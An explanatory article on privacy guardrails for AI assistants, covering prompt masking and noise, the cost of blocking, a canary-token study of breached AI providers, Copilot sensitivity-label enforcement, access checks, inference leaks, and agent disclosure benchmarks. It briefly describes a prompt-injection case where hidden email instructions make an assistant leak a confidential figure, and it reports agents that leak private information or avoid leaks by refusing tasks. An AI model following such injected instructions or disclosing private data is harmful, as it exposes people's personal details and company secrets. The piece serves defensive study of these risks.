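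The measured leak rate for these passages depends heavily on how leaks are counted. Labels leaked 11% of them under the strictest count, which records a leak only if the whole marked passage survives word for word, and 95% under the four-character count. The strictest count records no leak if a single word changes, while the four-character count records one if a single ordinary word is left unchanged. *LLM-Redactor* recommends combining labels, rephrasing and local answers partly because the combination leaks at most 0.5% of implicit identities, but that figure makes sense only under the word-for-word count.

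A small language model judged whether 20 of the altered texts still identified the same person or organisation. It said yes for 19 after labelling and for all 20 after rephrasing. The test is small, and the model also received the original marked passages, so it may have recognised people whom a stranger could not. Even so, the test gave no sign that rephrasing helped. If the true rate of yes answers after rephrasing were below 86%, the chance of getting 20 out of 20 would be less than 5%.

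This is probably because the prompt is about the relationships. An employee who asks how to handle the CFO's conflict of interest can't remove the marriage from the question and still get a useful answer. The company can accept the disclosure, keep the question on a local model, use protected hardware or tell the employee not to ask. Better detection only helps the company choose among these options.

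### Adding noise to every word

Masking and replacement protect only text that a detector has recognised as sensitive. Random word swaps don't need a detector, but they did little in *LLM-Redactor*, where the default setting changed about 1.8% of eligible words. The method in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) randomly changes characters throughout the prompt, also without a detector.

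The remote model repairs the text, then does the task. It can turn "cbrr/MpondenXe" back into "correspondence" because few other words fit. But an unusual surname has many plausible spellings, so the model often guesses wrong. The method relies on sensitive words generally being rarer and harder to guess than ordinary ones.

Differential privacy limits how much any output can reveal about the input. A parameter called $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values mean more noise. There are 94 printable characters apart from the space, and the method keeps each character with this probability:

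$$P(\text{kept}) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 93}$$

The method either keeps each character, with a probability that depends on $\varepsilon$, or replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. At $\varepsilon = 5.5$, a character has a 72% chance of being kept, so a six-letter name stays intact about 14% of the time. The table gives results for medical records, with GPT-4o mini as the remote model.

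| $\varepsilon$ | Characters kept | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 49% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5.0 | 61% | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70% | 18% |
| 6.0 | 81% | 83% | 34% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 89% | 64% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend 5.5 for this model. At that setting, a summary of the noisy record scored about 80% for similarity to a summary of the original. The score measures overall meaning, so it could stay high even if the summary gave the wrong dose of a drug. Damaged numbers are especially hard to recover, because the surrounding words rarely show what the digits were. Elena Marsh's date of birth, written as 03/06/1961, would survive intact only 4% of the time, which makes the age question as hard as it was with masking.

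The mathematical guarantee is also weak at useful settings. With $\varepsilon = 5.5$, a given output character can be about 245 times as likely under one original character as under another, and these factors multiply across a word. The evidence for protection therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which counted a sensitive word as protected unless the model restored it exactly. If the model restored "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", the name counted as protected, although a colleague would easily guess it. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a patient list or staff directory could also narrow down the possibilities.

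A name is easier to guess when it appears more than once, because the noise is different each time. Someone could line up five mentions and take the most common character in each position. At the recommended setting, this would recover a six-letter name in roughly 87% of cases, assuming they can tell which garbled words are the same name. A chatbot that resends the earlier conversation with fresh noise at every turn would create more copies to compare.

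Adding noise could still be useful for text full of identifiers that no detector recognises. For ordinary work, Presidio, the rule-based detector from earlier sections, generally preserved the meaning of the text well, but it protects only what it finds. A company could use a detector for known types of data and reserve noise for tasks that need only the gist of a document.

### When is blocking worth the cost?

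Which action is best depends on how likely the prompt is to be sensitive and what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged prompt is sensitive, $L$ the expected cost of letting a sensitive prompt through, and $W$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Sending the prompt has an expected cost of $pL$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$. Blocking is cheaper when

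$$pL > (1-p)W, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{W}{L+W}$$

Suppose a leaked customer name costs €20 on average and a wrongful block costs €5 of an employee's time. The filter should block a prompt when the probability that it contains a customer name is above 20%. When 2.6% of prompts are sensitive, the invented detector from the earlier section on false alerts is right in 32% of its alerts, so blocking makes sense. When only 1% are sensitive, the same detector is right in 15% of its alerts, so the company should let the flagged prompts through.

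Replacement adds a middle option. Suppose pseudonymising a prompt costs €1 in answer quality, whether or not the prompt is sensitive, and prevents 90% of the expected harm:

| Probability that the prompt is sensitive | Send | Replace | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €0.40 | €1.04 | €4.90 |
| 15% | €3.00 | €1.30 | €4.25 |
| 32% | €6.40 | €1.64 | €3.40 |
| 80% | €16.00 | €2.60 | €1.00 |

Replacement is now cheapest at both 15% and 32%. If the company could only block text, it would have to choose between frequent interruptions and frequent leaks in that range. For tasks like the Senior Saver letter, replacement could cost far more than €1, because the bank might wrongly turn a customer away.

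This works only if the filter has a realistic probability that a prompt is sensitive, and a detector's score often isn't one. If a detector trained on equal numbers of sensitive and harmless prompts gives a prompt a score of 90%, the odds that it is sensitive are nine to one in the training data. In an office where 1% of prompts are sensitive, the same evidence gives odds of nine to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A company that treated the score as the probability would block far too many harmless prompts.

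The same reasoning applies when a check fails to finish, because only the base rate is then available to judge the prompt. If 2.6% of prompts are sensitive, stopping the prompt is worthwhile only when a leak does at least 37 times as much harm as a wrongful block. PayPal's rule of never sending an unchecked prompt is easy to defend for payment data but would be harder to defend for a tool that mainly helps people write meeting invitations.

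These values are rough guesses, and $W$ should include the chance that a blocked employee sends the same text through a less protected tool. A correct block also makes extra work for the employee, who has to rewrite the prompt or find another way to do the task.

### What can follow a missed credential?

The harm from a leak depends on who gets the text after it leaves the company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an unusually direct test by Dragos, a security company. The researchers put fake secrets, called canary tokens, in about two million prompts, sent the prompts to AI services and watched for anyone using the secrets.

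Many of the secrets were fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so its use pointed to the route that had leaked it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the prompts travelled along about 2,000 routes between customer and model, and that the researchers found at least three breached AI providers. Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts, some within hours, to use a couple of hundred stolen AWS keys. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, says the earliest breach was in mid-July and that none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

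Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention, a setting that asks the provider not to store the text routinely. It gives little protection from an intruder who can read prompts as they arrive. McDaniel points out that a prompt can also pass through several intermediaries, each of which can read all of it, and that the customer's privacy setting binds only the first. (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool that removes secrets from prompts.)

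Not every use of a canary was theft. A Chinese-language summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that the AI company MiniMax found its own security system had been extracting web addresses from prompts and visiting some of them. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had identified and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. But the system had processed prompts marked for zero retention, so those customers did not get the data handling they had requested.

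OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, responded to the findings by removing three of them. It also announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 model endpoints, some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

A couple of hundred stolen keys in two million prompts is about one in 10,000. If that were the risk for each missed key, and misuse of a key cost €500,000, the expected cost of a miss would be €50. If a wrongful block cost €5, the company should block when the probability that the flagged text is a real key is above 9%. The credential detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were right 19% of the time, would exceed that threshold. If misuse cost €100,000 instead, the threshold would be 33% and the same detector would fall below it.

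But the average is a poor guide to any one company's risk. It leaves out keys that thieves copied but never tried, and it combines safe routes with breached ones. The Chinese-language summary reports that in one breach, attackers took everything the researchers sent to that provider during several short periods. A company using that route would have lost every key its filter missed during those periods, while one that contracted directly with a well-protected provider might have lost none. Choosing a safer route may therefore reduce the risk as much as improving the detector.

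Masking largely avoids the calculation for credentials, because hiding a key, real or falsely detected, rarely affects the answer. Logging is also more useful for credentials than for most other data, such as a customer's date of birth, because a company that discovers a leaked key can cancel it, though it may have only a few hours to do so.

### Rolling out a filter in stages

DLP programmes can start in a simulation mode like Microsoft's, which only records matches, then move to warnings and finally to blocking. PayPal's gateway has a similar shadow mode, but Sasidharan and colleagues describe it for spending and usage limits and don't explain how they introduced the data checks. They recommend running new rules in shadow mode first and warning people before blocking them.

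Part of that advice doesn't transfer to prompts. The gateway can email developers when they reach 90% of their budget, so a block rarely surprises them. A user whose prompt is blocked for containing a password gets no such notice. The nearest equivalent is a period in which the filter warns users but lets them continue.

Shadow mode works well for estimating false alarms. In the earlier credential example, reviewing all the alerts from 100,000 prompts would estimate the detector's precision to within about seven percentage points. But every real key would still go to the provider during the trial. It makes more sense to mask credentials from the first day and use shadow mode for names, dates and business secrets, where a mistake is more likely to spoil the answer.

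A trial of masking or replacement, unlike a trial of blocking, also has to test how the changed prompt affects the answer. The log can show which words the filter would have changed, but not what answer the changed prompt would have produced, because the user received an answer to the original. The company could run both versions of a sample of prompts on a model it hosts itself and ask the people who do the work to compare the answers. The sample should include calculations and eligibility decisions as well as letters and summaries, because a stand-in used in a calculation or eligibility decision can lead to a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

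Neither kind of trial shows how people will behave once the filter changes or blocks their prompts. To find out, the company could switch it on for a few teams and compare them with the rest. PayPal introduces new models and budgets to small groups for a fixed period, and the same approach would suit a prompt filter. Masking may hardly affect a team that writes marketing text, but a team that checks insurance claims may need different rules before it can work at all.

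## Can a filter screen what a model retrieves and infers?

The filters described so far look for known kinds of sensitive text in outgoing messages. They are less suited to an assistant connected to company files, which can retrieve a document that its user shouldn't see, combine several harmless facts into a sensitive one, or deduce something about a person that no document states. Retrieval is the easiest of these to control, because the documents already exist and the company can decide in advance who may read them.

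### How sensitivity labels keep documents out of answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches with the permissions of the person who typed the prompt, so it shouldn't retrieve a file that person can't open. A company can also add a DLP rule based on sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file or an email. Microsoft says that under such a rule, Copilot doesn't read items with a chosen label or use their content in its answers.

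The label rule can stop Copilot from processing a file even when an employee has permission to read it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can open a library of confidential board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. Copilot will summarise the papers for the analyst unless a label rule blocks it, and even then the analyst can still open the files by hand. Forgotten permissions like these probably mattered less when people had to know where to look for a file.

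The label rule also has gaps:

- It doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025.
- DLP doesn't scan files that a user uploads with a prompt.
- A blocked file can still appear in the answer's list of sources, so a title such as "Halden Freight merger timetable" could give away the secret.

Until 2026 the rule also applied only to files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Copilot's software looked up the label through the file's cloud address, so it couldn't find the label on a file saved to a laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a fix in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint supply the label directly. Microsoft planned to begin the rollout in April and revised the timetable again in June.

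Rules based on labels cannot protect unlabelled files. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control for its Cowork assistant that will exclude unlabelled items already classified as sensitive, and expects to release it in January 2027. The control should help when people forget to label files, but it will depend on detectors, which make the errors described in earlier sections.

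### The Copilot fault of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, although their DLP policies should have prevented it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives a detailed account. In an advisory dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix. TechInformed points out that public copies of the incident record don't show when the defect began or how many organisations and emails it affected.

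In a statement to ITPro, reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". It also said that users had written the emails Copilot summarised for them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the policies concerned what the AI was authorised to process, not what the user was authorised to read.

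Microsoft's statement is a good reason to think the fault itself exposed few secrets. But companies also use these rules to keep confidential text out of new documents. Someone who asks Copilot for a project update to send to a supplier may not notice that one sentence came from a confidential email to the lawyers. The fault removed a safeguard against that mistake, and no public evidence shows how often people then made it.

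The emails had the right labels and the policy named those labels, but the software didn't enforce the policy in Sent Items and Drafts. Better detection would have made almost no difference. If a company labels 95% of its confidential emails and 40% of those emails are in the two folders, a working rule protects 95% of the confidential emails and the faulty one protects 57%. Labelling every email correctly would raise the faulty rule's protection only to 60%.

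Enforcement failures are easier to test for than detection failures, because one failed test can reveal an enforcement fault, whereas estimating a detector's recall takes a large sample. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled email about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Even this reply confirms that a sensitive email about the project exists. A company could put a similar email in every folder and storage location, and repeat the test after software updates. The tester has to wait for the policy to take effect. Microsoft says that changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, and Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, reports much longer delays for some policies.

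### Checking everyone's access before retrieval

Copilot uses the permissions of the person who asks, but the answer often goes to someone else. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, it may search all of Alice's mail, including messages that Bob has no right to see.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant should retrieve only what everyone involved may read. If $D(u)$ is the set of documents that person $u$ can open, the assistant may use

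$$D(\text{Alice}) \cap D(\text{Bob})$$

for a reply to Bob, and must also check Charlie's permissions if Bob copied Charlie in. When a document fails the check, the system either asks Alice for consent or leaves the document out. If it sends emails without Alice's review, it has to leave it out.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to models that a company trains further on its own documents. Employees may use such a model only if they could open every document in its training data, since the model might repeat any of them. A model trained only on documents that all staff can open is available to everyone but may lack useful knowledge. Adding the finance team's files would limit it to people who can open all of those files. Bhatt and colleagues work at Microsoft, which uses a version of this method in a product called Copilot Tuning.

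They argue against relying on filters because a DLP check on the finished answer can't determine whether a sentence came from a document that Bob isn't allowed to open. It can look for card numbers or project names, but the same project name may be harmless in one reply and secret in another. A dishonest Bob could also hide instructions in an email, telling the assistant to look up a confidential figure and include it in an innocent-looking form. Checks for hidden instructions catch only some of them. If the system checks Bob's permissions first, the model never receives the figure and so can't reveal it, however well the instructions are hidden.

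This argument is strong when the company's permissions are correct, but Bertram's analyst would pass the check because the old permission still exists. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong.

The check can also be too strict. An outside customer can open almost none of the company's files, so if Alice wants to send that customer a price, the price list fails the check even though the customer needs the price. The assistant would have to ask Alice for consent in much of her work with people outside the company. Those requests would use up the same limited patience as other security chores, and Alice might start approving them without looking.

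### Can a language model write the access rules?

Keeping access lists correct takes a lot of work, so a company might ask a language model to do it. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 synthetic clinic documents and 24 invented people, including patients, doctors and billing staff. Pairing every person with every document gave 2,520 access decisions.

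Their system places fixed rules between the assistant and the documents, based on the document's label, the person's role and whether the person has a recognised connection to the patient. The third condition means a doctor can't open the records of every patient in the clinic. Rewording a request doesn't change the decision. When people wrote the labels, the system made all 2,520 decisions correctly, as expected of fixed rules.

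Six language models, in seven configurations, then wrote the labels instead. They chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of the documents but were much worse at listing who should have access. The weakest configuration matched the correct list for only 23% of documents. When Thornton and colleagues gave a model the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed, depending on the configuration.

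They also tested 214 cases based on court decisions about US medical privacy law. The best configuration was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A program that permitted everything would have been right more often, in 194 cases, or 90.7%.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe a document's content but can't decide who should receive it, which seems a fair summary of these results. Documents rarely record which nurse works with which patient, so even a much better model would lack some of the information it needs. The company could give the model a staff list and written access rules, but someone would have to write and maintain those rules.

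### Combining facts and guessing traits

Access checks don't stop an assistant from revealing a secret that it infers from documents the employee is allowed to read. For example, an employee might ask why the finance director is so hard to reach. The assistant finds three trips to Rotterdam in the director's shared calendar, a web page showing that Halden Freight has its head office there, and an invoice from a firm that advises on takeovers. It suggests that the company may be about to buy Halden Freight. The employee had permission to open all three sources, and none mentions a takeover.

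Labels on the assistant's output have the same limit. Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest sensitivity label among their sources (Kusenberg, 2026, *Copilot Created the Document*). This helps protect summaries, because a reworded version of a confidential memo keeps the memo's label even when fingerprinting no longer recognises the text. But if the calendar and the invoice are labelled "Internal", a report about the suspected merger will be labelled "Internal" too.

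An employee with a free afternoon and a reason to look could have deduced the same thing without AI. The assistant does the searching in seconds, and it may include the conclusion in an answer to someone who asked about something else.

Models can also infer personal traits. By 2013, researchers were predicting private traits from Facebook likes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, age and gender from ordinary text whose writers hadn't meant to reveal them. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), this kind of profiling is a long-standing research area, and language models have made it more accurate and easier to do at scale.

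More recent systems are very good at inferring personal attributes from text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects clues across a person's posts to guess attributes such as age, income and occupation. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of synthetic posts with eight attributes, and 84.6% of the time on another dataset, PANDORA. Strong methods that only read the text had similar success on SynthPAI. Real text may be harder, and *Beyond PII* notes a shortage of real-world datasets for this research. Some attributes are also easy to guess by chance. A random guess about someone's sex, for example, is right about half the time. Still, these results leave little doubt that removing names and numbers from someone's writing can leave a lot of personal information behind.

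GraphProfiler also identifies the posts behind each guess, and it cites evidence for over 98% of its predictions. A privacy tool could use this to show a person the few posts that reveal an attribute, so they could rewrite those and leave the rest alone. A chatbot guardrail could do something similar with a long conversation, but it would need to keep the earlier messages and check them together.

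### The same fact for different recipients

Whether an inference is harmful depends on who receives it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five features that describe a flow in this theory. The table applies them to two invented messages about an employee's health.

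| Feature | Message to a doctor | Message to a travel coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | The employee | The employee |
| Sender | The employee's assistant | The employee's assistant |
| Recipient | The employee's doctor | A colleague who books hotels |
| Type of information | Type 1 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes |
| Terms of the transfer | In confidence, for treatment | To book a room |

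The message to the doctor is proper and the one to the colleague usually isn't, although both contain the same fact. A detector that searches only for sensitive passages will treat them alike, so it must either wrongly block the first or wrongly allow the second.

DLP has always handled part of this problem, because its policies can distinguish a payroll provider from a stranger. It is harder to encode the conditions under which a recipient should get the information. The travel coordinator might properly learn about the employee's diabetes if the employee wanted help finding a clinic near the hotel, but the recipient's address would be the same if the employee hadn't asked for help.

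### A hotel request with nothing to mask

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, use a hotel booking to show how an assistant can disclose a condition without naming it. This invented request follows their example:

> Please book a room with a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medicine. Could the hotel also provide carbohydrate counts for breakfast?

The request contains nothing from the eight categories that OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for, so the filter should leave it unchanged. A travel coordinator could still guess from it that the guest has diabetes.

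The guess comes from combining the two clues. Assume that one traveller in 200 has type 1 diabetes, and that these travellers are 30 times as likely as others to ask for a medicine fridge and 20 times as likely to ask for carbohydrate counts. If the clues are otherwise independent, the odds after reading both are

$$\frac{1}{199} \times 30 \times 20 \approx 3$$

or a probability of about 75%. The fridge alone would give 13%, and the carbohydrate counts alone 9%. A filter that checked each sentence separately might reasonably allow both.

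To test how often this happens, Huang and colleagues gave five models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money problems. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, transport and meals. The test counted leaks only where the task didn't require the sensitive information. Another model read each reply and made up to three guesses about the user. To correct for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memories contained no sensitive records.

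The table shows the results when the models had an instruction not to share more personal information than necessary.

| Model | Named the attribute | Attribute guessed from the reply | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

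The instruction helped and barely reduced task performance. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 10.3% of cases and leaked it through clues in 40.8%. With it, the model never named the attribute, but its replies still revealed it in a quarter of cases, which a test that checked only for the name would have missed.

The percentages overstate the risk from a single ordinary email. Each case involved five replies and counted as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The guessing model also had instructions to look for private attributes, which a travel coordinator probably isn't doing. Some of the clues were obvious. The word list for diabetes didn't include "insulin", so a reply that mentioned insulin could count as a leak by inference. A longer list would catch "insulin", "kosher" and "halal", but it would do little to catch a request for a quiet room away from the elevators,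 which was one of the clues to insomnia.

In another test, Huang and colleagues removed the attribute's name from the stored records but left the details that pointed to it, such as a list of diabetes supplies on a tax form. With the privacy instruction in place, removing the name barely changed how often GPT-6.1 Sol's replies revealed the attribute on the first guess (21.0% before, 20.6% after). A guardrail that masked "type 1 diabetes" in a retrieved document would probably do equally little to prevent this kind of leak.

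The assistant can often avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. They also suggest the assistant warn the user and get approval when a reply might reveal something sensitive. This rightly leaves the decision to the user, but the assistant first has to recognise the risk.

### Checking and repairing the answer

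A filter on the model's answers can, in principle, catch an inference before anyone reads it. But chatbots send their answers in small pieces, so the filter must either delay the answer until it is complete or risk catching the inference after the user has read it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, designed a method called Self-Sanitize to deal with this. It works in four steps:

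1. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and estimates whether the answer is becoming a privacy violation.
2. The system holds back the most recent tokens, so the user doesn't see them immediately.
3. If the average estimate over several tokens passes a threshold, the system stops the answer and deletes the tokens it was holding.
4. It adds an instruction to repair the answer, and the model continues from the last text the user saw.

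One test asked models to infer personal attributes from synthetic comments. The table gives averages over four models. The second column shows how often the models guessed the attribute correctly, so lower is better. The last two columns show general conversation quality out of 10 and performance on legitimate questions about example documents. Higher is better for both.

| Defence | Correct guesses | Conversation | Document questions |
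|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 7.05 | 43.4 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 46.0% | 6.47 | 35.2 |
| Model reviews its finished answer | 22.1% | 6.20 | 14.3 |
| Second model checks prompts in parallel | 7.5% | 5.17 | 18.4 |
| Self-Sanitize | 3.0% | 7.04 | 42.0 |

The parallel check prevented most of the guesses but also ruined many legitimate answers. Self-Sanitize did better on every measure, with about 2% more processing overhead and 8% more delay. A good answer check can therefore add little processing and delay, at least in a laboratory.

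Most companies couldn't install this method in front of a commercial chatbot, because it needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside providers don't normally offer. A company running its own model could use it, and a provider could build it in. Fu, Wang and colleagues tested it on downloadable models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They also tested an approach that works with any chatbot, having GPT-4 rewrite the comments to hide personal attributes before the other model saw them. This reduced correct guesses to 18.2%.

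The attribute test was also easier than the hotel problem in one respect, because every harmful request explicitly asked the model to work out something private and the classifier could learn to recognise that purpose. In the hotel example, nobody asks for a diagnosis, and the assistant is trying to get the guest a suitable room. The reduction from 45% to 3% is good evidence that a model can stop itself from carrying out requests to profile people, but weak evidence that it can notice unintended clues in a helpful email.

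Huang and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a separate model that would check a draft for clues and rewrite it before the assistant sends it. That model would also need information about what the task requires, or it might remove the mention of the fridge along with the medicine.

### Agents that send data through tools

An agent is an assistant that can act through other programs, for example by sending an email, searching the web or sharing a file. Each action is a tool call, in which the model supplies the details the program needs, such as an email recipient's address. This makes an agent's output easier to control than a chatbot's in one way, because the guardrail can check where the data is going before it leaves. DLP policies have used the data's destination for decades.

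Microsoft offers a simple version for Copilot, though the feature was still in preview in spring 2026. An administrator can block web searches for prompts that contain something like a passport number, while still letting Copilot answer from the company's own files. This keeps the passport number from going to an outside search service.

Deciding what information a legitimate recipient should get is harder than knowing where the information is going. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues gave agents 125 simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. In the standard test, each task involved four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. The nine models tested made at least one improper disclosure in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but conveyed only 53% of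 the necessary information, so its low rate came partly from doing less of the task.

Instructions to protect privacy had a noticeable cost here, unlike in the hotel study. These are the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025:

| Instruction | Tasks with an improper disclosure | Necessary information conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
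| Consider sender, recipient and each item | 22.1% | 84.9% |

Over 100 tasks, the last instruction would prevent about six improper disclosures, but the agent would leave out about 33 more of the 400 items that recipients needed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a disclosure would do. It may not be worthwhile for routine updates to colleagues, but it probably is for negotiations with another company.

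Users can make leaks more likely without meaning to. When users listed relevant sources for GPT-5 without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of tasks with an improper disclosure nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of the necessary information. An employee who tells an agent to include everything from the last three meetings could cause this kind of leak.

Newer agents vary widely. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer and found that success at tasks did not reliably predict restraint. A low leak rate can also be misleading, because an agent may achieve it by refusing tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases and refused only 1.7%, while GPT-5.4 kept its leakage fairly low mainly by refusing. An agent that refuses half its tasks and leaks in 14% of all cases is leaking in 28% of the tasks it attempts. If a company gets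 such an agent to refuse less, it may get more leaks along with more finished work.

Checking everyone's access before retrieval wouldn't fix this either. In *CI-Work*, the necessary and the sensitive information both come from the user's private files, and the recipient may not have permission to open any of them. A strict check would block the quarterly figures the manager asked for along with the gossip about a colleague. The company could let the agent draft the message and require the user's approval before sending it outside the organisation. Approval requests will work best if they are rare and show the user which sentences came from restricted files.

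Rules about destinations are most useful when a tool has no good reason to receive a certain kind of data. An agent that processes customer records could be allowed to send data only to the company's own systems and each customer's registered email address. Unlike a detector, this rule also stops the agent from sending reworded or encoded data anywhere else.

A tool call to a permitted destination can still reveal a secret. An agent working on the merger might search the web for "Halden Freight takeover tax rules". That query contains no passport number, card number or other standard identifier, so a rule like Microsoft's would allow it unless the company had added the project's terms to its list. For a few very sensitive projects, switching off web search would be simpler, though it would make the agent less useful.
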